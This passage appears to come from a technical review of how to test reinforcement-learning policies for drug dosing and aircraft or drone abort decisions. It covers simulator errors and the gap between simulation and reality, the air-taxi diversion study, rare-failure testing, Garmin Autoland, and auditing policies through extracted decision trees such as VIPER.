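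Another problem is that some of the association between agreement with the policy and time in range probably arises because good control leads to agreement. When the INR is already between 2 and 3, the usual advice is to leave the dose alone, and most doctors do. Doctors at a centre whose patients are easy to control will therefore agree with almost any sensible policy. Petch and colleagues also built a policy that never changes the dose, and its score would show how much of the association arises this way.

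Adding age, weight, other drugs and other patient details slightly weakened the model's association with time in range, from 6.78% to 6.49%, possibly because the larger model had learned patterns that did not carry over to the fourth trial. The researchers want a randomised trial before anyone adopts the policy, and they acknowledge that it improves little on the simple rule. The rule never changes the dose by more than 15%, whereas the learned policy recommended an increase of more than 20% in 63% of cases with an INR below 1.5.

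## Testing policies in simulators and finding where the simulator is wrong

Real records of aborts and rarely given doses are scarce, but a simulator can supply outcomes for both, and an assessor can repeat a test thousands of times. The results are useful only if the simulator responds to the policy's choices as the real patient or vehicle would.

### How the simulators work

Dosing simulators usually combine a pharmacokinetic model, which tracks where a drug goes in the body, with a pharmacodynamic model, which calculates its effect. For the anaesthetic propofol, *Advanced DOA Regulation with a Whale-Optimized Fractional Order Fuzzy PID Framework* (2025) uses three compartments that represent different tissues. The drug enters the first compartment and moves between them at rates that depend on the patient's build. *Whale Optimization Algorithms based fractional order fuzzy PID controller*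 (2025) describes the next step, which converts the concentration at the site of action, C, into a brain-activity index called BIS. A common form of the equation is

BIS = B₀ × (1 − C^γ / (C₅₀^γ + C^γ))

where B₀ is the reading when the patient is awake, C₅₀ is the concentration with half the maximum effect, and γ sets how steeply the effect rises. Anaesthetists aim for a BIS between 40 and 60.

Suppose B₀ is 100, γ is 2 and C₅₀ is 4. A concentration of 4 then gives a BIS of 50, which is the target. In a more sensitive patient, whose C₅₀ is 3, the same concentration gives a BIS of 36, which means the anaesthesia is too deep. A policy trained only on the first patient would not have encountered this response.

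De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies*, trained policies on a model of givinostat, a drug in development for a chronic blood cancer. Every 28 days, the policy keeps the dose or moves it one step up or down a seven-level scale to try to bring three blood measurements into range at the same time. Across ten simulated populations, a single policy for everyone succeeded in 77% of patients, compared with 83% for the protocol clinical experts wrote for the drug's Phase III trial. Policies trained separately on a model of each patient succeeded in 93%, with no severe toxicity. Doctors would need an accurate model of each patient to get that benefit in a clinic, and building one takes measurements and time.

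Diabetes simulators create virtual patients by varying the parameters of a glucose and insulin model. *Joint State-Parameter Inference Enhances Estimation Performance in Model-Based Digital Therapeutics* (2026) uses a simulator that draws each patient's insulin sensitivity at random and models exercise. Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, used 17 parameter sets from ten real patients. They added sensor noise and random meals, and their policy kept glucose in range 73% of the time. In an earlier test, they had to stop the simulation for five virtual patients whose glucose reached extreme levels. Ten people are too few to represent everyone who might use an insulin pump, even if each is simulated for many days.

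Vehicle simulators for abort research tend to be simpler. They model how fast the battery drains, how likely it is to fail, and how the risk varies from place to place. Realistic failure rates are hard to estimate because developers of a new aircraft have few failures to learn from.

Developers can also train a neural network on logs from a patient or machine and use it as the simulator. This saves them from writing the equations, but the network has to extrapolate whenever the policy does something that was rare in the logs.

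### How a policy exploits errors

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to two sources. The simulator may misrepresent the physics from the start, or the real system may drift while the simulator does not. Both problems also occur with hospitals and aircraft, where treatments change and batteries age.

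Even random errors make the policy that scores highest in a simulator look better than it is. Suppose a developer compares 20 policies that would all score 70 in reality, and the simulator's error for each has a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest simulated score will be about 79. With 1,000 policies, it will be about 86.

Training adds to this effect by changing the policy in whatever way raises its simulated score. Suppose a drone simulator models the battery as delivering full power until it is empty, although a real battery weakens before then. A policy trained in this simulator can learn to turn back a few minutes too late, and doing so will improve its score.

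*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows that ordinary accuracy checks can miss these errors. Singh rebuilt a published neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot, trained walking policies in it and in modified versions, and tested them in a separate physics model. All 18 copies that he fine-tuned on data from the physics model predicted its behaviour better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Every simulator he trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall over or stand still.

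Small errors can build up because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Singh found that the training method with the best accuracy one step ahead had 2.6 times the error of the alternative after two seconds. The simulator's uncertainty estimates ranked errors well but were far too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, whereas a well-calibrated estimate would have included 68%. These tests covered one gait on flat ground and used no real robot, so we cannot infer from them how often a real one would fall.

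*WEVO* (2026) tested real robots on three handling tasks. Extra training in a simulator made the policy worse on all three, with success rates falling to 30%, 0% and 0% over 20 trials each. The researchers think the policy exploited visual differences between the simulator and the real scene. They also trained policies in a second simulator, built using recordings of the real robot, and success rates there and on the real robot rose together. When these policies were tested in the first simulator, their success rates stayed nearly level on two tasks and fell substantially on the third, even though they had improved on the real robot.

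A less realistic simulator can be good enough for choosing between actions. *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a simplified model of linked oscillators to choose interventions. Choosing by predicted outcome worked well, but choosing by how accurately the model reproduced the system's path did worse than choosing at random. This failure did not occur in another kind of system the paper tested, so it is not a general rule. For dosing and abort, the assessor should test whether the simulator ranks decisions correctly, as well as whether its predicted curves are accurate.

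### The air-taxi study

In an MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA study of electric air taxis over New York City, Alvarez and colleagues ran one of the most detailed simulated tests of a policy that can divert an aircraft. The study extends a framework from *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Breeden, 2023).

Up to 100 aircraft fly at once between 29 landing sites, called vertiports, along an existing helicopter network. Each aircraft has its own copy of the policy, which can steer it to its destination, to another vertiport or back to its departure point. At each step, it can follow the planned route, keep its present course, or turn left or right by one or five degrees. The policy receives the aircraft's energy, speed and position, the wind, the level of hazard nearby and at the next two waypoints, and the distance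 and direction of every vertiport.

The hazards are wind, no-fly zones, densely populated areas, worn or failing batteries, and regions where the navigation system works poorly. In this study, "loss of control" means that poor navigation prevents an aircraft from reaching its next waypoint with an acceptable safety margin. The simulator then ends the flight.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +1 |
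| Reaching another vertiport | +0.5 |
| Returning when the direct way to the destination is unsafe or too far | +0.5 |
| Returning when the destination was safely within reach | A penalty of up to 0.25, larger with more energy left |
| Running out of energy | −2, plus a penalty based on the people below |
| Losing control near a hazard | −0.24 |
| Each step within 1 km of a hazard's centre without losing control | −0.12 |

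There are also small penalties for low energy, for each turn and for time in the air. The researchers tuned the values by hand, one at a time.

Oddly, the penalty in the table for losing control is about an eighth of the penalty for running out of energy, although both end the flight. A policy near a hazard can also receive a smaller total penalty by losing control at once than by staying there safely for three steps. The per-step penalty for being near a hazard may still keep the policy well away, as intended, because eight steps there cancel almost all of the reward for arriving.

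#### Training and results

The researchers used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The policy first learned to reach its destination, then to divert when energy was low, then to avoid hazardous regions and no-fly zones. The fourth task added wind and the fifth added population density. Each task took about 68 hours on a supercomputer. Training two learned agents, SACD-A and D2MAV-A, required more than 798 million simulated flights, or 266 million flying hours.

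For the main test, the researchers simulated 100 days of traffic and placed one navigation hazard where most aircraft would normally fly through it.

| Policy | Aircraft reaching a vertiport |
|---|---|
| SACD-A (learned) | 95.2% |
| D2MAV-A (learned) | 91.6% |
| Hand-written rule | 76.1% |
| No intervention | 46.2% |

Only 0.07% of aircraft lost control under SACD-A, compared with 21.8% under the hand-written rule. The researchers repeated the test with starting energy of 20 to 90 kWh instead of 20 to 250 kWh. The results were similar, though more aircraft ran out of energy. This test was harder, but the training had included the lower range.

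During training, an agent forgot some of what it had learned. When the researchers moved from low energy to hazardous regions, it learned to avoid losing control, but then got worse at this as it began to favour saving energy. To counter this, they stored more past experience for the agent to relearn from, eventually eight million steps. They also tested the agent on ten simulated days after every 1,000 rounds of training and kept a new version only if its average reward was higher. That average can rise even when the agent loses a skill, so an assessor should rerun the tests for every earlier task after each stage.

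Some of the learned routes may also be unsuitable for real operations. Alvarez and colleagues show an example of flight paths with unexpected features. The reward slightly penalizes turning, but it doesn't account for whether an air traffic controller could anticipate the route or a passenger would tolerate it. The study also leaves out the collision-avoidance system that would share control of a real aircraft.

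#### Was the rule a fair baseline?

The comparison was fair in that the hand-written rule had the same information as the learned agents, plus a map of the corridor network. The rule also diverted an aircraft when energy was too low or it detected a hazard, and looked for the shortest acceptable route to a vertiport.

However, the rule accepts any route where the hazard value is no higher than 0.2. By the published formula, such a route can pass about 480 m from the hazard's centre, while the reward penalises the learned agents for coming within 1,000 m. A value of 0.2 is also more dangerous than it looks, because the simulator compares the value with a random number and, under its published settings, a single comparison at 0.2 would end more than half of flights.

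Alvarez and colleagues report that a lower limit reduced loss of control but made more aircraft run out of energy on longer routes. They attribute this to the rule's limited information about the hazards. They do not report results for a range of limits, which would show how well the rule could perform with the best limit.

The figures also depend heavily on the one hazard in the traffic's path. About 2% of the rule's flights and nearly 5% of SACD-A's ended in neither a landing nor a loss of control, and most of these presumably ran out of energy. So if the rule could avoid the hazard without using much more energy, it might match or beat the learned agent. The study shows that deep RL can learn to fly around this hazard, but a better rule might do so without 798 million practice flights.

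The researchers planned to give the rule a casualty estimate and a method for assessing risk in flight, and to test moving and multiple hazards. They do not appear to have published that comparison. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) provides a stronger baseline. Its hand-written planner scores landing sites on reachability, wind and suitability, and discourages landing at military fields and busy commercial airports.

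Later work with deep RL has mostly addressed related problems, such as keeping aircraft apart. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, De Alvear Cardenas and colleagues) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) both study this problem. In the second study, the learned policies had fewer losses of separation than an established classical method, and training with noisy positions made little difference to safety. Neither study updates the air-taxi results on when to divert.

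### How well dosing simulators predict patients

A dosing simulator should predict what would have happened to a real patient on a different dose. Nobody can observe that directly, so developers use indirect tests.

One way to test an insulin policy is to replay a real glucose record with the doses changed. Suppose a person's glucose was 180 mg/dL after 2 units of insulin, and the model assumes that each unit lowers it by 40. The replay gives 140 for 3 units, which may be a reasonable estimate. For 6 units it gives 20, which is probably wrong because the body releases its own glucose when levels fall dangerously low. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own replay method. The method keeps real sensor noise and the effects of unrecorded events, but it becomes unreliable when the new doses differ greatly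 from the old ones, which is when an assessor most needs a simulator.

The same study also uses an open-source diabetes simulator, not the commercial version that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. The open-source simulator omits influences such as illness and hydration. An assessor should check which version a developer used before relying on the regulator's acceptance. *DiabAgent* (2026) likewise warns that differences between its simulator and real physiology limit how far its results apply to patients. Its developers plan to build personal simulators from device records and test them on records not used to build them.

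*TWICE* (2026) provides such a test for intensive care. Its neural network learns from patient records to generate a patient's future one event at a time, including measurements, laboratory tests and orders. The network's top prediction for the next event was right 75.0% of the time at 571,002 random points in 8,938 stays that the developers used for validation, compared with 20.1% for a simple model that uses only the previous event.

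Much of this accuracy comes from hospital routine. The network correctly predicted 90.6% of laboratory tests, which staff often order on a schedule, but only 64.3% of the ranges in which measured values fell. It predicted six orders after abnormal readings about as well as a conventional statistical model did. These results suggest that TWICE imitates usual care well, but they do not show what would happen if a policy departed from it.

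Such departures are difficult to simulate because doctors give more of a drug to patients who respond poorly to it. In a model that only compares patients, a vasopressor could therefore appear to lower blood pressure. This is the drug titration paradox, and *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) analyses the bias it causes when researchers estimate drug effects from records. A simulator can reproduce ordinary care accurately and still get the direction of a dose's effect wrong. According to the review *Medical world models* (2026), simulators that update as treatment proceeds are closer to a goal than to a mature clinical tool.

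Testing the same policy in a simulator and in people would measure the gap more directly, but few researchers have done so. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, Zarei and Torgerson (2025) found that most of the 26 studies they reviewed relied on simulation or past records. The three RL controllers in their summary of methods had been tested only in simulation. In an earlier exception, *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014), Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues trained a controller on simulated patients and then used it in human volunteers. They reported good control compared with published results for other methods. Learned insulin policies have also been tested in patients, and the section on clinicians and patients covers those trials.

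*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) measures the gap between simulated and physical tests more clearly. A learned policy steered a medical robot's instruments through blood vessels. It succeeded in 81% of simulated attempts but only 23% of attempts in a physical model of the vessels, probably because small errors built up over the long route. The 23% is for the policy working alone, but success was much higher in several of the modes in which a clinician shared control.

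### Methods for finding the gap

#### Changing the parameters

The simplest method is to change the simulator's parameters and see when the policy starts to fail. Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, tested chemotherapy policies on 100 virtual patients whose tumour growth and drug sensitivity varied by up to 10%. That range is narrow compared with the propofol example, where a 25% difference in C₅₀ was enough to put a patient outside the target. The policies also received the exact size of every tumour subpopulation as input, which no doctor can measure.

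The test should include conditions that were fixed during training. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) did this with a driving policy for J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The policy's developers had reported 90.11% success. In 1,152 new trials, the policy completed the turn 18.7% of the time. Failures were concentrated in trials that changed something training had never varied, such as the weather or how steady the car was at the start. The researchers chose demanding conditions, so the 18.7% does not predict everyday success, but it does show that the original figure covered only a narrow range of conditions.

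Policies also need to be tested against measurement errors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) studies cancer treatment guided by PSA, a blood marker. Errors of up to about 20%, which are realistic for a PSA test, removed much of the benefit of a policy trained on exact readings. A policy trained with such errors kept its benefit but did worse than the first policy when readings were exact (45.94 months instead of 50.35). Varying the training conditions like this is called domain randomisation, and it protects only against the kinds of variation that the developers include.

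#### Using a deliberately wrong model

An assessor can also test the policy in a simulator that contains a known mistake. In the earlier abort example, finishing takes 40 minutes, a rescue takes ten, and a defective drone fails at a rate of 0.01 per minute. If the belief in a defect is 0.30, the policy should continue, at an expected cost of 1.09. But if the real failure rate is 0.02, the expected cost is 1.82 for continuing and 1.54 for aborting, so the policy should abort.

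The simulator understated the cost by 0.73, but better training could recover only 0.27 of that, by making the policy abort. The other 0.46 arises because the real drone is more dangerous than the simulated one. Assessors should report both the total gap and the recoverable part, because the size of the gap alone does not show whether the policy's decision should change.

A mistake in a simulator can look minor and still affect the results. *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026) searches for doses of levodopa and carbidopa, drugs for Parkinson's disease. Changing the model's measure of error from the absolute difference to the squared difference had almost no effect when the method learned from preferences between treatments, but strongly affected the results when it learned from individual outcomes. An assessor should therefore change the form of the model's equations as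 well as the numbers in them. For mission abort, one assumption to change is the Markov assumption about failure times, which added up to 16% to costs in Sun and colleagues' drone study.

#### Searching for rare failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a policy has no more than 4.5 accidents per 100,000 hours, the rate given earlier for medical helicopters, would take about 67,000 hours of testing without an accident.

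An assessor can make dangerous conditions more common in a simulator and then correct the estimated crash rate to account for this. Suppose a severe gust occurs on 1 flight in 1,000 and causes a crash half the time. A run of 1,000 ordinary simulated flights has a 61% chance of containing no crash at all. If the assessor adds a severe gust to half of the flights, about 250 will crash. Each counts as 0.002 of a crash, because gusts are 500 times as common as in reality, so the estimate is 0.5 crashes per 1,000 flights, which is correct. This is importance sampling again, and here the assessor knows the probabilities because they are set in the simulator. If severe gusts are in fact ten times as frequent as the simulator assumes, the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate.

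Another method is to find the point at which failure begins. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) simulated a small drone landing after one motor lost about half its power. The researchers chose a control method for each motor, then tested their choice on new simulated flights. For one motor, they then ran 30 landings at each of several power levels between 49.52% and 49.58%, and fitted a curve to the chance of a safe landing. The result is most useful as a warning that a tiny change in power near this level can decide whether the drone survives. A pilot could not measure a failing motor's power that precisely, so an abort policy should leave a wide margin.

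#### Adding real hardware

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulator with real equipment. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter chased a simulated one in an indoor arena, so the two could not collide. The researchers compared the flight logs with the simulation to measure the error. For an abort policy, an assessor could connect the real flight computer and sensors to a simulated aircraft, then delay a signal or cut power to a sensor.

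Real flights can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a learned policy on a small aircraft. Early flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the vision system was at fault. They replaced the physical target with a virtual one at a known position, and the policy could then intercept it. They also found that the aircraft had sent data 10 to 20 times a second in early flights, whereas the policy had trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second.

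*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a staged plan for such flights. The drone would start on a tether inside a netted arena, with a speed limit that rises from 1 to 3 and then 5 metres per second as it meets the criteria at each level. Researchers would interrupt its computer and radio link, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. The trials have not begun. In simulation, between 22.2% and 42.8% of missions ended in a crash even with a run-time guard, and the plan does not allow real flights until these results improve.

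Once several policies have been tested both in the simulator and in reality, the assessor can check whether the simulator ranks them correctly. *Tacinf* (2026) does this for robot grippers with eight versions of a policy. It uses the correlation between simulated and real scores, and a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it, or zero if there is none, then averages the results. Suppose three policies score 80, 60 and 30 in reality but 85, 90 and 40 in the simulator. The simulator puts the first two in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 20, so the average is (20 + 20 + 0)/3, or about 13 points. Singh found an easier check that also ranked simulators well in a secondary test. It takes a policy already known to work and runs it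 in each simulator. For dosing, current clinical practice could serve as the known policy.

### Abort policies in the field

In 2023, Rodrigues and colleagues found that none of the abort models they reviewed had a known practical use, and this still appears to be true. More recent models, including Sun and colleagues' model of a power-line drone, also rely on numerical examples and simulation. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a flight test of a learned policy that decides when to divert or abort.

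Researchers have tested learned policies that handle parts of an emergency. *Ask to Land* (2026) reports real flights in which a quadcopter landed on a platform, but the quadcopter did not decide whether to land. This is typical, since learned landing methods generally assume that someone has already chosen the site, according to *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, Sayyed and Konar (2026) trained a policy to recover a simulated F-18 from a spin. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar work for a jet trainer, and company experts judged the simulated recoveries better than those of classical methods.

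Developers often use a fixed rule to decide when to stop, even when a learned policy controls the flight. In *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026), the emergency response starts when the battery falls below 20%, regardless of the policy's output.

Garmin Autoland, the best-known automatic emergency landing system in service, also uses rules that engineers wrote. It was first certified in May 2020 and is now on more than 2,500 aircraft (Daleo 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands (AVweb, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

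Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* describes decision trees that engineers built by studying how pilots choose an airport. The system gives weights to fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and other factors, then ranks the airports in 0.8 seconds or less. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* reports that test pilots checked these choices and that Garmin had completed 800 flights in one aircraft model by spring 2019. An assessor can trace an odd choice of airport to a particular weight and correct it, which is much harder with a neural network.

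By October 2026, Autoland had only one recorded use in a real emergency. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. According to an operator statement in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over. A Bulgarian report, BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, adds that they chose to leave the system on. One success in one emergency is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, so confidence in Autoland still comes mainly from its test flights and certification.

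Autoland also makes an easier decision than a mission-abort policy does. When a pilot is incapacitated, finishing the planned trip no longer matters, so the system does not have to weigh completing the mission against saving the aircraft. It also assumes that the aircraft still works, and AVweb's *Garmin’s Autoland* notes that it cannot make up for a failed engine or an empty tank. A mission-abort policy may have to decide whether to turn a drone back before anyone knows if it has a defect, and Autoland's record provides no evidence of how well a policy would make that choice.

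## Extracting a readable rule for audit

Engineers can read Garmin Autoland's rules directly, but they can learn very little from the weights of a deep RL network. Policy extraction therefore fits a small readable rule, usually a decision tree, to the network's behaviour. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blood pressure is below 65 mmHg, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf that gives an action.

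### What an auditor looks for

An auditor wants to know the thresholds at which the policy's action changes and how they compare with clinical guidelines or operating manuals. The auditor also looks for absurd actions and, after an incident, must be able to reproduce the decision from the readings at the time.

If a policy has only a few inputs, the auditor can plot the network's output directly instead of building a readable copy. Augustin, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing*, did this for a deep RL policy that chooses warfarin doses from the latest INR, the patient's age and two genes. For one type of 50-year-old patient, the policy starts with 21.5 mg, gives 12 mg when the INR is between 2.1 and 2.7, and gives less when it is higher. But at an INR of 5.05 or more, the dose goes back up to 5 mg, which would push the INR higher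 still. Training had included few readings that high. As a result, the policy severely over-treated a few simulated patients, which nobody could infer from its overall success rate of 65.8%.

The same kind of plot works for an abort policy that depends only on the estimated probability of a defect and the minutes left. Extracting a rule becomes useful when a policy has too many inputs to plot this way, such as a sepsis policy with 47.

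### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER:

1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action there would cost, and draw a training set in proportion to the weights.
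4. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
5. Run the tree in the simulator, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, and add them to the data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and keep the tree that does best in testing.

Step 5 matters because a tree's small mistakes can lead to states the network never reaches. A tree fitted only to the network's own runs has no examples of how to recover from those states.

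The weight in step 3 is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network from state s, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the cost of taking the worst action once and then following the network again. In the earlier abort example, with 40 minutes left and a 10-minute rescue, a wrong decision costs 0.07 at a belief of 0.40 and 1.41 at a belief of 0.90. VIPER would draw the second state about 20 times as often.

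With two actions, the weight equals the expected return lost by choosing the wrong one. With 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, it equals the loss from choosing the worst combination, so the tree-fitting step penalises a neighbouring dose as heavily as a disastrous one. For networks that produce action probabilities but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as Q. The weight then reflects how strongly the network favours its action, which may be a poor guide to harm.

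In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves) that matched the network's perfect score. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. A person can trace a single decision through the 769-node tree but can hardly take in the whole policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead extracts compact programs that experts can read and edit. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify an extracted tree step by step. They rerun the policy after each change and keep the change only if a statistical test shows that the total reward is not unacceptably worse. A rare but vital branch may have little effect on total reward, so an auditor should repeat such a test on the critical states alone.

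VIPER also needs a simulator. Developers who have only patient records cannot run a tree on patients to see which states it reaches. They must either skip step 5 or use a learned model of the patient, which can introduce errors.

### How a tree can agree 99% of the time and miss every abort

Fidelity is the share of states in which the extracted rule chooses the same action as the network. Suppose the network aborts in 100 of 10,000 test states. A rule that never aborts agrees with the network in the other 9,900, so it has 99% fidelity even though it misses every abort.

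This can happen because of the minimum leaf size, a common setting in tree-fitting programs that keeps the tree from fitting noise. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) set it to 5% of patients for a tree of vasopressor choices. At that setting, every leaf of a tree fitted to 10,000 states would hold at least 500. Even if one leaf held all 100 abort states, it would also hold at least 400 others. Each leaf takes the action of the majority of its states, so the tree would always continue.

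VIPER's weights may not prevent this. If the abort states have a belief of 0.90 and the rest have a belief of 0.02, their weights are 1.41 and 0.95. The second weight is also high because turning back a healthy drone wastes a mission. Weighting therefore raises the abort states' share of the training data from 1% to only 1.5%.

The tree that never aborts misses all 100 aborts, whereas another tree catches 95 of them but also turns back in 200 states where the belief is 0.30 and the network would continue.

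| | Never aborts | Aborts too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 99.0% | 97.95% |
| Network's aborts reproduced | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Unnecessary aborts | 0 | 200 |
| Added cost over the 10,000 states | 141 | 47 |

The tree that aborts too readily has lower fidelity than the other tree but adds only a third as much cost. Its unnecessary aborts add little cost because they happen at a belief of 0.30, which is close to the threshold of 0.37. If they had happened at a belief of 0.02, the added cost would have been 196, and never aborting would have been better. Counting the aborts a tree catches is therefore not enough to judge it either.

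Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement can be even more misleading by constructing a problem in which one policy differs from the best policy in a single state and earns nothing, while another hardly ever agrees with the best policy and earns almost the full reward. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a similar result in video games, where a simple formula fitted to one network had 82.9% fidelity and scored badly, while a tree fitted to another had 54.7% fidelity and scored better than that network.

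An auditor should ask for three other results.

- **Agreement on critical actions.** For each action that matters most, such as an abort or a stopped infusion, the developer should report how many of the network's choices the rule reproduces and how many it adds. The number of cases matters too. A rule that reproduces ten aborts out of ten could still miss about a quarter of them in the long run.
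- **Loss of value.** The developer runs the rule and, at each state it reaches, subtracts the Q-value of the rule's action from V(s). Bastani and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the average total over a run equals the difference in expected reward between the network and the rule. This holds only for the states that the rule reaches, and only if the Q-values are correct.
- **Behaviour in rare states.** The developer should state how many examples lie behind each leaf, and vary each input up to its extremes to see what the rule and the network do. This is how the rising warfarin dose would come to light.

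The test data must also include the dangerous cases. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA* fits a second model to explain a braking policy in a driving simulator. The researchers removed collision states before fitting, so a good match on the remaining data does not show how the policy brakes in a collision.

### A warfarin policy in three lines

In *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing*, Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2024) reduced a network to a rule short enough to fit on an index card. They trained the network on simulated patients to adjust the dose weekly, using the last two INR results, the previous dose and its duration. The training penalised using many different dose changes and favoured leaving the dose unchanged. In testing, the network used only three actions and kept the dose the same in 62.2% of decisions. The researchers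 then fitted a decision tree with the latest INR as its only input and merged similar leaves by hand.

| INR | Dose change |
|---|---|
| 2.27 or below | Increase by 60% |
| Above 2.27, up to 2.94 | None |
| Above 2.94 | Decrease by 50% |

A doctor can see at once that this rule makes unusually large dose changes within the target INR range of 2 to 3. It raises the dose by 60% at an INR of 2.2 and halves it at 2.95. The two clinical protocols used for comparison rarely change a dose by more than 10% or 15%. If a patient on 5 mg alternated between low and high readings, the dose would go to 8 mg, then 4, 6.4 and 3.2 mg. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues suggest that the reward, which penalised the squared distance from an INR of 2.5, may have made the policy act before patients left the range. They also expect that a different group of patients might produce different cut-offs.

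| Time in range, simulated patients | Network | Three-line rule | Better of the two protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sensitivity to warfarin | 84.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| Sensitive | 86.4% | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| Highly sensitive | 82.0% | 49.3% | 27.0% |
| All | 85.1% | 78.0% | 68.8% |

The rule performs almost as well as the network in patients with normal sensitivity but 33 percentage points worse in highly sensitive patients. The overall fall of seven points obscures this difference, which is clear even though the network's results come from a separate set of 2,000 patients.

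The network used the same three dose changes as the rule, so the loss comes from when the rule makes them. The rule treats an INR of 2.9 the same whether it is rising or falling, and ignores the previous dose. The researchers also fitted the tree only once, to the network's own treatment decisions. They had a simulator, so they could have run the tree, added the states it reached to the training data, and fitted it again, as VIPER does. Doing this with the previous INR as an added input would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

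### Policies that are readable from the start

Developers can train a readable policy directly instead of copying a network. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) grows a decision tree during RL and adds a question only if it raises the expected future reward enough. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) also optimise trees directly, so no information is lost in converting a network to a tree.

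A learned policy can itself be a readable formula. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy, tested on simulated patients, that calculates the percentage change in an insulin setting as a weighted sum of measures of recent high and low glucose. An auditor can check the sign of each weight and would easily spot an error such as low glucose leading to more insulin.

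#### Ventilation

In *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024) applied a version of Conservative Q-Improvement to records of 10,739 periods of ventilation. The policy sets the size of each breath, the pressure that keeps the lungs open and the oxygen concentration. The reward favours higher blood oxygen and penalises large breaths and high oxygen concentrations, both of which can cause harm.

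A decision tree up to five questions deep, trained with penalties, never used large breaths or high oxygen concentrations. A deep RL network trained with the same penalties used high oxygen concentrations 11.75% of the time. Without the penalties, a tree of the same depth used high oxygen concentrations 99.25% of the time. A tree with so few leaves has difficulty reserving a setting for the few patients who need it.

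Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and performance, reporting that the tree did worse than the network for patients whose oxygen saturation ended below 95%. These patients' saturation fell by 1.87 points on average under the tree and rose by 0.63 under the network. But these outcomes are modelled, and only 0.30% under the tree and 0.13% under the network ended that low. Even if the researchers used all of the roughly 2,150 test episodes, they would be comparing about six patients with about three, and the three may not be among the six.

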